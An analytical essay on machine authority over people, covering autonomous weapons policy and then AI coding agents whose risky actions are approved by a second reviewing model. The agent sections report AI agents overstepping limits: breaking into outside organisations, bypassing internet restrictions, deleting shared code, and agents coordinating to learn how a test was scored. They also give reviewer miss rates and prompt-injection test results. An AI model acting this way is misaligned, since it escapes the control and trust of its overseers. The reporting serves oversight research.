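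Aegis, the combat system on American cruisers and destroyers, connects radar, computers and longer-range missiles, and the crew can choose how much to automate. In the most automatic mode, it launches missiles at any contact that matches criteria the crew has entered, such as speed, height and direction. Sailors are still on the loop, meaning they watch and can block a launch with a switch.

Permission to fire comes in stages. Years in advance, the Navy tests the weapon and accepts it into service. Senior commanders then issue rules of engagement, which set out when a ship may use force. The captain decides when to switch on the automatic mode, perhaps hours before an attack. After that, the machine's authority is limited to deciding whether a particular object meets the criteria for firing, though a mistake can kill people.

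People can also die when a weapon isn't allowed to fire on its own. In May 1987 two Iraqi missiles hit the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf and killed 37 sailors. The crew had left the ship's Phalanx on standby. In January 2024, according to US officials, the Phalanx on the destroyer USS Gravely shot down a Houthi cruise missile about a mile from the ship.

Automatic weapons have also hit friendly forces by mistake. In 1991 a Phalanx in automatic mode on USS Jarrett fired at decoy metal strips that the battleship USS Missouri had released, and some rounds hit the Missouri. In 2003 American Patriot batteries, which defend against aircraft and missiles from the ground, shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 that had been misidentified as missiles, killing three airmen. A Pentagon advisory board later concluded that the batteries had worked largely automatically and that the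 Army had trained their crews to trust the software.

Human approval doesn't guarantee a better decision. In 1988 the captain of the cruiser USS Vincennes ordered his crew to fire at what they took for a diving Iranian fighter. It was an airliner, and all 290 people aboard died. The ship's Aegis system had recorded that the plane was climbing.

### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" permits

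The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, dates from November 2012. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the 2012 edition defined an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Phalanx in automatic mode fits this definition.

The U.S. Department of Defense's current directive, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and three to approve it again before troops receive it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third official is the under secretary responsible for research at the first review and the one responsible for acquisition at the second. A weapon needs a new review if changes to its algorithms, missions,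 targets or surroundings take it outside the original approval.

Weapons used the way Phalanx and Aegis defend a ship are exempt from this senior review but still need ordinary procurement approval. To qualify, a weapon must have a supervising operator and may attack only "materiel" (objects such as missiles, not people). It must also be defending a staffed base, or a craft with people aboard, against attacks that leave little time to respond or arrive in overwhelming numbers. A separate exemption covers the defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations.

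Every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon, exempt or not, must be designed to let the people in charge exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The directive never defines "appropriate". The Arms Control Association pointed out that the 2023 edition still left it undefined, and Human Rights Watch (2023) called that edition a missed opportunity to clear up the ambiguity. The vagueness is partly deliberate. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the US government explained that the right level varies with the weapon and its use, and that judgment requires human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but not manual control.

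The rest of the directive gives the phrase some meaning. It excludes a weapon that its trained operators can't understand or deactivate. A weapon must also finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask for further instructions. A drone that flew beyond its assigned valley in search of tanks would break that rule.

But the directive doesn't require a person to approve each shot, and it doesn't ban machines from attacking people. Breaking Defense quoted an official at the 2023 release as saying it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". The Pentagon can also waive parts of the process. According to AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, Congress now requires notice within 30 days of any waiver, including the reason for it, a description of the weapon and how long the waiver is expected to last.

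### The order to rewrite it

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), says earlier administrations slowed AI adoption with "undue bureaucracy". It also calls for AI systems that are controllable and respect the chain of command. It gives no new wording for the directive, so it could lead either to lighter reviews or to a modest revision.

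The deadline was 3 September, and NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* also put it in early September. News coverage up to early December mentions no updated directive. The Pentagon may have met the deadline by issuing a revision without publicity, but the 2023 text is the latest publicly known version.

Some members of Congress tried to limit the revision before it appeared. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, asking how the Pentagon would reduce the risks of a revision that shortened testing or curtailed human judgement. He warned of friendly fire and harm to civilians, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill that would keep lethal force under human authority, O'Shaughnessy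 and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*. In October the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to put such limits in the bill, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.

The US armed forces have revised their unpublished manual on choosing targets, Bloomberg reported in June 2026 in a story NDTV ran as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. According to a new chapter on the future, a human in the loop currently initiates actions, but practice is expected to shift to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and fast wars and enemy progress in AI "may require" completely autonomous systems. The manual also warns against relying on AI output without human oversight.

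A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI technologies do not select or strike targets autonomously. The Navy's Phalanx gun does select and strike targets autonomously in automatic mode, so the statement can be true only if "AI technologies" excludes older software that follows written rules. The lenient and strict readings of the first test differ on whether such software counts as AI.

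Some evidence also suggests that weapons teams don't always follow the Pentagon's 2021 principles for responsible AI, which are less binding than the directive. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by Congress's audit office of ten officials, each working on a different project. Four said their project's requirements did not match the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. The sample is small, at ten of more than 300 projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage. But the office that teaches the principles had filled only three of its ten posts.

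Hegseth wants many more drones, and in September 2026 he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together the military's scattered drone programmes. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command should start operating by 1 October 2027. The memo covers organisation and production, not who approves a strike. Still, an army with far more drones than people to fly them will struggle to keep a person approving each action.

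### The talks in Geneva

International law is unlikely to settle the question soon. Countries mainly negotiate the issue under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. In November 2026 its 128 member countries agreed to "elaborate" an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons over the next two years, according to Banner and Backbone's *No Binding Killer-Robot Rules Before 2028*, a newsletter that draws on reports by Reuters, the Guardian and others.

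Some countries refused to accept the word "negotiate", so the weaker "elaborate" replaced it, and the result may not be legally binding. Nearly 100 countries had pushed for binding rules soon. Russia, Israel and the United States opposed that, and Washington had proposed five more years of work towards a non-binding text. The convention decides by consensus, so one government can block an agreement. Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia had been filibustering, while the American delegates had looked for a compromise.

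Even if the talks succeed on time, they will not produce a text until 2028, and governments would then need time to adopt it. So for much of the period to the end of 2031, the main limits on these weapons will be national policies and the existing laws of war. Those laws require an attacker to distinguish soldiers from civilians, and they protect soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. The Red Cross doubts that autonomous weapons could recognise such soldiers.

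### AI pilots with a human in the cockpit

The most capable machine-learning systems in military aircraft have much less authority than Phalanx. In December 2022, the US Air Force and DARPA began letting AI agents fly the X-62A, a modified F-16. In September 2023, one flew it in mock dogfights against a human pilot in another F-16. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could take control at any time, but DARPA said they never had to during the dogfights.

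The X-62A is a one-off research aircraft, but the newer trials use ordinary F-16s. Engineers have added a kit to these jets that connects the AI to the flight controls and sensors without altering the core software. DARPA (2026) announced in July that one of them was flying under AI control at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. A pilot stays in the cockpit to monitor the AI and check that the flight meets its test objectives, and can flip a switch to change between human and AI control.

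The pilot decides when the AI flies and when it stops, and can take the aircraft back without its agreement. Control therefore passes in the opposite direction from what Lawless and his colleagues predicted. Nothing DARPA has described gives the AI authority to judge the pilot unfit or to refuse to return control. The F-16's Auto GCAS, which follows written rules, has more authority over a pilot than the learned agent does.

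These flights also do not count as ordinary service, because Eglin's crews fly to collect data for the developers, not to carry out missions. Brigadier General James Valpiani, who ran the programme, said many hard questions remained about how well combat AI would perform in real warfare and how far it could be trusted. DARPA plans to test several agents in flight and eventually to let human pilots command teams of uncrewed aircraft.

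### Drones that finish the attack themselves

In Ukraine, control has moved from people to machines more because of jamming than because of doctrine. Many attack drones send video to a pilot, who steers by radio. The link often fails near the target because of jamming or because the drone has dropped behind a hill or a building. Terminal guidance software takes over for this last stretch, tracking the image of a target the pilot has marked on the screen and steering towards it. At 25 metres a second, a drone needs the software for only 20 seconds to cover the last 500 metres.

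Both sides use forms of terminal guidance, and there is good evidence that it works. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. These are estimates from people involved in the war, not the results of a controlled trial, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

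The pilot still makes the main decision. He chooses the tank and begins the attack, and the software only continues it. But after the link fails, nobody can call the drone off, even if a civilian car pulls up beside the tank.

Claims that drones choose their own targets have much weaker support. In 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker told New Scientist that its Scout drone had carried out a few attacks without human involvement, but a manufacturer benefits from such claims. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence, which had examined captured examples of a Russian drone, the V2U, said it could search for and select targets with AI. Ukraine, too, has reasons to publicise Russian advances. A powerful processor in the wreckage shows what a drone might be able to do, but not whether software picked the target on a given flight.

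An earlier case from Libya has the same problem. UN investigators reported in 2021 that forces there had used the Turkish Kargu-2, a drone they said could attack without a data link to its operator, but they didn't establish that it had attacked anyone on its own. In November 2026, people were still remotely controlling the AI-assisted weapons in use in Ukraine and Gaza, according to NPR reporting that Banner and Backbone summarised.

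### Does a person who reviews afterwards have any authority?

Burak Oktenli, who studies the governance of autonomous systems, argues in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point that supervision can be a formality. If a machine acts by default and finishes before anyone can intervene, he writes, it has in practice acted without authority, and the commander "owns the consequence but never owned the decision". Checking individual actions doesn't fully solve this, because steps that each look harmless can together cause serious harm.

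His argument is too strong for Phalanx, because the captain made an earlier decision about a narrow class of objects that almost always threaten the ship. The argument fits better when a commander sends drones to attack "enemy vehicles" across a town. The commander has approved only a description, and who is killed depends on what the software classifies as matching it.

The opposing argument is that a force that waits for approval will lose to one that doesn't. The targeting manual's prediction of more autonomy is based on this argument, and Lawless relied on it when he cited hypersonic missiles. It is convincing for missile defence, where the speed of the incoming missile limits the time to respond, but less so for most attacks on ground targets, because a parked launcher or a command post may stay where it is for minutes or hours. In those cases the pressure to act quickly comes from competition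 with the enemy, and a commander can choose how much risk to civilians to accept for a faster strike.

Oktenli, too, wants to avoid slowing every machine to human speed. He proposes a check outside the AI system, so that an enemy who deceives the AI can't also make it exceed its limits. The machine would wait a fixed time before a high-stakes action and abort if authorisation hadn't arrived. It could reposition or collect sensor data by itself, but would need a person's approval for a strike near protected civilian buildings.

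When nobody answers, aborting is a sensible default for a machine carrying out an attack, because the usual result is a missed opportunity. But if the machine is defending a ship, aborting lets the incoming missile hit, so a single rule for both cases would be dangerous in one of them.

The same difference limits the five-second minimum that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes for reviewing lethal decisions. The group has to exempt urgent decisions, because five seconds is all the time Phalanx has against the missile in the earlier example. For slower attacks, five seconds is enough to notice an obvious error and veto the attack, but not to find out whether the building beside a naval base is a school. In 2026 the Pentagon was investigating a strike that killed an estimated 120 children at such a school in the Iranian city of Minab.

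A minimum review time also limits how many machines one person can supervise. A reviewer who spends five seconds on each strike and never pauses can review 12 a minute. If 100 drones each found a target at once, the last drone would wait more than eight minutes, and its target might have left by then. The force would have to add reviewers, send fewer drones or stop reviewing each strike.

The Space Review's *Space autonomy needs an authority architecture before 2027* imagines an American early-warning satellite in geosynchronous orbit with seconds to dodge an approaching threat. It argues that the Space Force should decide in advance what a satellite may do by itself, because distance makes human approval impossible. The article is wrong about distance, since a radio signal takes only about a quarter of a second to travel up to that orbit and back. But people would take too long to interpret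 the data and get approval through the chain of command.

Jamming is a better reason to give a satellite permission in advance, because operators can't approve its actions after they lose contact with it. The essay proposes written thresholds for independent action, limits built into the hardware and a tamper-proof record that commanders can audit once contact returns. The audit would come too late to control what the satellite did, but it could show whether the satellite had stayed within the limits people had set.

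The essay describes a scenario that includes both a small evasive move and the use of countermeasures, but the evasive move is much easier to authorise in advance. SpaceX's Starlink satellites already move to avoid predicted collisions without a person approving each manoeuvre. Directive 3000.09 excludes unarmed craft and cyber operations, so it wouldn't govern an unarmed military satellite that did the same.

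### Applying the five tests

Each entry again gives the most demanding reading that the system passes.

| System | AI-based | Takeover | Self-authorisation | Advance authority | Ordinary service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx and Aegis in automatic mode | Lenient: written rules | Fails: crew switches it on | Lenient | Strict | Lenient: routine since the 1980s, but no takeovers |
| AI-flown X-62A and F-16s | Strict | Fails: pilot hands over control | Fails: pilot decides when | Strict, for tests only | Fails: a trial |
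| Drones with terminal guidance | Strict, where trained software tracks the target | Fails: pilot hands over control | Fails: pilot picks the target | Lenient: no way to revoke it once the link is lost | Lenient: combat use, but no takeovers |
| Drones said to choose their own targets | Strict, if the claims are true | Fails: nobody is flying | Strict, if the claims are true | Unknown | Unproven |

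None of these systems passes the takeover test, because armed forces let them act against the enemy but give them no authority over their own operators. A captain who lets Phalanx fire on its own gives up the decision to fire for a while but keeps command of the ship.

The result would be different if the 2019 bet was about autonomous weapons, as the AI Bookie editors later described it. A judge might then ask only whether a machine had fired without a human approving the shot. Phalanx and Aegis could do that decades before the bet, so the bettors would have needed a stricter condition, such as a learned system choosing a human target. Public evidence doesn't yet establish that this has happened in routine use.

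## Do AI agents now approve their own actions?

AI agents now take many actions without human approval, and in some products a second AI model has replaced the person who used to approve the riskier ones. An AI agent is a language-model system that carries out multi-step tasks by using software tools, such as a web browser or a computer's command line. Since August 2026, Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, has used a second model to approve riskier actions by default on most plans. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, offers the same feature in its programming agent, Codex, but users have to switch it on. Agents from both companies also exceeded their permissions in 2026, and both companies paused some work in response.

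### One command under three settings

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to tidy a project, and the agent prepares a command to delete a folder of old test results. The command bypasses the recycle bin, so running it would permanently erase the results if the folder holds the only copy.

Under the most cautious setting, Claude Code shows each command and waits for a person to approve it. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, approval used to be required by default for every file change and command. The programmer has to remember what is in the folder to make a good decision.

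A written rule can approve the command instead. Anthropic offers a setting that lets Claude Code edit and delete files inside the project folder without asking, though it still asks about files elsewhere. Anthropic notes that the program, not the model, enforces such rules, so the agent can't get around them by arguing. But this rule checks only where a file is, so it would approve deleting the only copy of the test results just as it would a scratch file.

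Codex relies on a written boundary even when a person is supposed to approve its actions. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the standard setting lets Codex edit files and run commands in the project folder without asking, inside a "sandbox" that the operating system enforces. Codex asks before it changes files outside the folder or uses the internet. It would therefore normally delete the test results without asking, because they are inside the sandbox. It protects the project's saved history, so the programmer could recover any file already saved there.

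In the remaining setting, "auto mode", Claude Code first applies the user's written rules. It lets the agent read files and edit most project files, and sends most other actions, including the deletion, to a second model. Before some destructive commands, it also checks the project for unsaved work and passes on the result. By default, the second model blocks the agent from irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session began. It would probably block deletion of the old test results unless the programmer had named the folder, but it would probably let the agent delete a folder it had created an hour earlier.

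An instruction is supposed to count as permission only if the user names both the action and the specific thing that makes it dangerous. If a user tells the agent to wait for a review before releasing new software, the agent can't lift that restriction by concluding that the review has happened. But the second model finds such restrictions by rereading the conversation, and it can miss one if Claude Code has shortened a long conversation to save space. Anthropic therefore recommends a written rule for any restriction that must hold.

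Anthropic doesn't let the second model decide whether to erase the whole disk or the user's home folder. No setting automatically approves a command to do either, although people who have turned off all the other checks can turn off this check too.

When the second model blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and looks for another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking a person. If the agent is running in an automatic script, there may be nobody to ask. In March 2026, Claude Code ended the run in that case. By late November, it refused the action but let the agent keep working.

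### How the second model decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a two-stage decision about whether an action may run. The model first answers yes or no, with instructions to block the action if in doubt. If the answer is yes, the action runs; if it is no, the model reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step, and its second answer is final.

Anthropic tested the two-stage check on 10,000 real actions from its own staff's sessions. The first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5 percent of harmless actions, while the two stages together wrongly blocked 0.4 percent. But of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted, the first stage alone let through 6.6 percent, and the two stages together let through 17 percent.

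The overall miss rate is

m = m₁ + (1 − m₁) m₂,

where m₁ is the share of dangerous actions that the first stage misses and m₂ the share of the rest that the second stage releases. With m₁ = 0.066 and m = 0.17, m₂ is about 0.11. The second stage therefore released about one in nine of the dangerous actions that the first had stopped, along with about 95 percent of the harmless ones. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent.

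In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model correctly identified the danger but misjudged how much authority the user had given. For example, a user asked Claude to "clean up" a set of proposed changes, and the model treated this as permission to overwrite shared history.

Anthropic and OpenAI disagree about what the reviewing model should see. Anthropic gives it the user's messages and the agent's actions, but removes the agent's explanations and most of what the agent has read. This prevents the agent from talking the reviewer into a bad decision and keeps hostile instructions on web pages from reaching the reviewer. But the reviewer also can't tell, for example, whether the agent looked up a job number or invented it. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer in Codex also sees the agent's visible messages and the results of its actions, but not its hidden reasoning.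 Anthropic found that this kind of material made its own reviewer worse, but that may not be true of OpenAI's.

The reviewer is less independent than an outside auditor would be. Claude Code normally uses Claude Sonnet 5 as the reviewer, and sometimes falls back on the same model that is doing the work. Two models with similar training may overlook the same danger. There is still a reason to separate the roles, because the reviewer, unlike the agent, is not trying to finish the task. OpenAI's *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent optimised to finish a task is under pressure to treat an approval step as another obstacle.

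Claude Code's default rules also block some more literal forms of self-approval. The agent may not approve its own proposed code changes, merge changes that no person has approved, or operate the controls that set its own permissions.

Delegation between agents can also make an unauthorised task appear authorised, because the first agent's instruction looks to the second like an order from a user. Claude Code therefore checks the task before handing it over, while the task can still be compared with the user's original request. It reviews the work again at the end, but by then it can only attach a warning.

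### Error rates, and what they leave out

Trębacz and colleagues follow 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI to illustrate how rarely the agent needs a person. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. An automated reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After those refusals, the agent found a safer alternative four times and stopped to ask the user three times. A person approving every request by hand would have been interrupted 720 times instead of three.

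OpenAI calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant" because it doesn't enlarge the sandbox. That is true of the written limits, but it understates the practical change, because a request sent overnight no longer has to wait for somebody to wake up and can go ahead within moments.

In tests with artificial examples, the reviewer refused 90.3 percent of actions that went beyond what the user wanted. It refused 99.3 percent of actions that resulted from "prompt injection", in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, when the test covered running hostile code, stealing secrets and uploading data to outsiders. When Trębacz and colleagues included destructive deletions and tampering with data, the rate fell to 90.2 percent, though they judged that most of the extra misses were not serious. These rates exclude the 9,280 actions that stayed inside the sandbox, where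 our imaginary folder would have disappeared. The researchers also warn that a model hiding its intentions could make a request that looks harmless.

Auto mode did worse in a stress test summarised in besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*. The test's 128 scenarios varied how many things an action could affect and how much damage it could do. Auto mode let through 115 of 142 actions that exceeded the agent's authority (81 percent) and blocked 22 of 111 acceptable ones. Part of the reason is that edits inside the project skip the second model, but that model also missed 70 percent of the excessive actions it did review. The account is second-hand and the test was built to be difficult, so the results can't give the miss rate in normal use, but they do suggest that Anthropic's 17 percent depends heavily on which actions are tested.

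If dangerous actions are rare, most of what a reviewer stops will be harmless, as with the imaginary detector of suicidal pilots. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, a reviewer that caught nine in ten of those and wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of the rest would stop more than four harmless actions for every dangerous one. That ratio could be disastrous in a cockpit, but the companies can tolerate it because an AI agent usually needs only one more attempt after a mistaken block.

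### Would a person have caught it?

Anthropic based its August change partly on an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, described in its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The testers worked on coding tasks in a special environment and approved commands as they went. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent).

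Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the tester had approved, and testers blocked six that auto mode had allowed. If both had reviewed every command, they would have caught 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6 percent, which is less than one percentage point more than auto mode alone. The testers' catch rate also fell during a session, from about 17 percent early on to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

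The experiment probably underestimates careful users, because the testers had no project of their own to lose. A programmer might look harder at a command that could destroy a month of work. But real users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's requests, while they reject 39 percent of the plans it proposes before starting a job. Some of those rejections are surely about quality rather than safety, but the difference suggests people pay more attention to a few substantial decisions than to hundreds of small ones.

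Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting data from a live database, occurred in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because people chose their own settings, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. A model also graded the sessions.

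Anthropic commissioned a company called Trajectory Labs to try 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83 percent succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with auto-review. But only 0.09 percent on average succeeded against the Claude models with all permission checks turned off, so the test provides little evidence of what the reviewer adds. In another test, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. Auto mode missed 12 percent of them at first and 7 percent after Anthropic improved it.

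Simon Willison, a software developer, reported the launch of auto mode in *Auto mode for Claude Code* (Willison, 2026). In August he accepted that it was better than constantly asking people to click "OK", but pointed out that 11 percent of the dangerous commands in the experiment would still have gone ahead. Anthropic also advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### The default spreads

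Auto mode began as a research preview on 24 March 2026. On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's plans for individuals and teams. On 22 October Anthropic announced that most of its Claude apps would also default to it. By 24 November it was the default in the latest version of Claude Code for interactive use on every plan and cloud provider. Users who had chosen another default kept it. Organisations with special settings for American health data still start in manual mode, as do automatic scripts. In those scripts, Claude Code refuses any action that needs approval unless the script's authors have arranged for it.

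OpenAI has been more cautious with its customers than with its own staff. Its permissions guide, *权限*, recommended in September that people start with "Ask for approval" for most tasks. In the desktop app, users have to enable auto-review in the settings before they can choose it. Among OpenAI's staff, auto-review already accounted for most use of the Codex desktop app in April, measured by text processed. OpenAI combines it internally with a compulsory sandbox and a list of internet destinations that the agent may reach.

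### How often do people let agents run?

Many users had stopped approving each action before Anthropic changed the default. The best data come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). Among people who had signed up for Claude Code since September 2025, those with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent.

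Experience may have increased people's trust, but cautious users may also have given up before reaching 750 sessions. Experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9 percent of its turns (stretches of work between the user's messages), compared with 5 percent for newcomers. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving steps in advance to watching and stepping in, or from "in the loop" to "on the loop" in the terms used for weapons.

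Most turns were short, with a median of about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand went from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January. Few people will watch a screen that long in case something goes wrong. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* later reported that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default.

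Anthropic also took a random sample of 998,481 "tool calls", single uses of a tool by agents that other companies had built on its models. About 73 percent appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and 0.8 percent, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible, such as an email to a customer. Claude made these classifications, and for privacy reasons Anthropic's staff couldn't read the underlying data to check them. Software engineering made up nearly half of the sample, so the figures are weaker evidence about agents in hospitals or banks.

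By summer, some users had almost no checks left. Anthropic reported that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. About half of active command-line users had written a rule to pre-approve some commands, and many of these rules allowed any code in a language such as Python, which is nearly the same as allowing everything. Auto mode adds a check for these users, but it may remove a better one for the minority who read every request carefully.

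### Agents that lead research or spend money

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" was 26 percent in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Work counts if Claude takes the lead under human supervision, a level of automation that Anthropic labels AL4. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. In June it had argued in *When AI builds itself* that public tests can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside the companies. That is a fair reason to publish such figures, but outsiders can't easily check evidence from inside a company.

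Leading a piece of work is also different from having authority over it. A junior scientist can lead an experiment and still need a signature to buy equipment. We can't tell from the 26 percent figure how many of Claude's steps went ahead without approval, or whether Claude could have continued after a supervisor told it to stop.

Agents that spend money are also in everyday use, usually with narrow authority. In November 2025 Amazon began letting customers tell its shopping assistant, Rufus, to buy an item automatically if the price fell to an amount they had chosen. The customer authorizes the purchase in advance and doesn't approve it when it happens. The software needs little discretion, since it only has to compare two prices.

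Agents with wider discretion over money are harder to document. In February's sample of tool calls, Anthropic found a group of agents that traded cryptocurrency for profit. Their average autonomy score was 7.7 out of 10, but Anthropic couldn't determine whether the trades were real or simulated.

### Authority that nobody granted

In all the cases so far, somebody gave the agent permission, even if only by leaving a setting unchanged. Agents have also acted as if they had permission when they didn't. The mild cases look like overeagerness. Anthropic keeps an internal log of them, and in one entry Claude misinterpreted an instruction and deleted a project's shared branches (parallel versions of its code). In another case, Claude couldn't upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public website instead, but auto mode stopped it.

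Other cases in 2026 were much more serious. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that the main aim seemed to be to learn how the test was scored.

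At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, the earliest in April. In September it disclosed a fourth incident. A misconfigured test is partly a human error, because the people running it gave the models access they hadn't intended.

A second model that approves requests offers limited protection against this kind of behaviour. OpenAI's reviewer examines an action only when the agent asks to leave the sandbox, so it can't block an agent that finds a way out without asking. Anthropic's reviewer examines more actions, but it too depends on the program around the agent working as intended.

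The companies responded by pausing some work on their strongest models. In August OpenAI announced that it had imposed a two-week pause on the training that prepares its latest models for release. Anthropic stopped its outside hacking evaluations and suspended some higher-risk training for several weeks. On 20 September an agent in training at OpenAI bypassed its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run. By 25 September it had said it would also pause all other training, testing and use with tools for its most capable models, and would resume training only when confident it had additional safeguards.

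Reuters reported on 28 September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the public release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. That autumn, Anthropic was extending auto mode to more customers. The two decisions are compatible if the released models stay within their limits more reliably than Astra did, but the evidence for that comes mostly from the companies themselves.

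### Applying the five tests

Each entry is again the most demanding reading that the system passes.

| System | AI-based | Takeover | Self-authorisation | Advance authority | Ordinary service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code in auto mode | Strict | Disputed | Strict | Strict where an employer sets the conditions; otherwise lenient | Strict, if its decisions count as takeovers |
| Codex with auto-review | Strict | Disputed | Strict | Strict where an employer sets the conditions; otherwise lenient | Strict, if its decisions count as takeovers |
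| Agents with all checks turned off | Strict | Fails: user hands over control | Fails: no conditions to judge | Lenient | Lenient: routine, but no takeovers |
| Agents in the 2026 breaches | Strict | Unclear how much control they gained | Fails: no authority to apply | Fails: nobody allowed it | Fails: evaluations |
| Automatic purchases at a set price | Lenient | Fails: customer delegates | Lenient | Lenient | Lenient: routine, but no takeovers |

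Auto mode could be counted as a takeover because programmers used to decide whether each risky command ran. In August, Anthropic gave that decision to a model for those who had never chosen a setting, and told them in a notice. The model can also overrule an operator who is awake and has given a clear instruction. Auto mode suspends the user's rules if they are broad enough to let any code run, and it is designed never to approve sending secrets to outsiders, even if the user asks. In OpenAI's Codex, a user can approve a refused action for one more attempt, but that attempt goes back to Codex's reviewer, which can refuse again if the policy doesn't let users overrule it.

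The opposing reading is stronger. People give the reviewer control by choosing a setting, and in Claude Code the user can change it back with one keystroke unless an employer has fixed it. If the reviewer blocks a command, the programmer can usually type it himself. A train driver has no such alternative once Positive Train Control has applied the brakes. Lawless and his colleagues also predicted a machine that would judge its operator, whereas the reviewer judges the agent's actions.

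Anthropic's experiment shows how close the two ideas are. The company measured how poorly people review commands after the first 50, and responded by changing the default for nearly everyone. It could instead have built software that detected when a particular user started approving everything within a second, and took over approvals from that user alone. A learned system would then be taking control from an inattentive operator in everyday work. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI describes such a function in its guides to permissions.

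## What holds delegation back?

Machines sometimes take control when they shouldn't, and regulators don't yet know how to certify learned systems for critical jobs. European law will require human oversight of many AI systems, and a company whose machine takes control may have to pay for the harm it causes. In 2025 and 2026, European regulators began writing rules for learned systems in aircraft and lawmakers postponed the oversight requirement, but manufacturers' exposure to lawsuits grew. People have a poor record of supervising machines, which is a reason both for caution and for giving machines more authority.

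### The arithmetic of false takeovers

A power to take control is worth granting if it prevents more harm than it causes. Per hour of use, let r be the rate of real emergencies, d the share of them that the machine detects, L the loss that each rescue averts, f the rate of false takeovers and C the cost of each one. Granting the authority pays when

r × d × L > f × C.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a real emergency happens once in a million hours and the machine detects 95 percent of them. Each rescue prevents a loss of 10,000 units, and a false takeover happens once in 100,000 hours. Over ten million hours, the machine makes 9.5 rescues and 100 false takeovers, or about ten false takeovers per rescue. The rescues prevent 95,000 units of loss, so giving the machine this authority reduces total loss only if each false takeover causes, on average, less than 950 units of loss.

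So a false takeover can be allowed to do almost a tenth as much harm as the accident the machine is meant to prevent. A fighter that climbs unnecessarily for a few seconds is well below that limit. MCAS was well above it because its mistakes could destroy the aircraft.

The safer the operators already are, the harder it is to justify a takeover. If better training halved the rate of real emergencies, the limit on the harm from a false takeover would fall from 950 to 475, even with the same machine. Airline crews seldom need rescuing, so a system for airliners has to be much better than one for a private aircraft with a single pilot.

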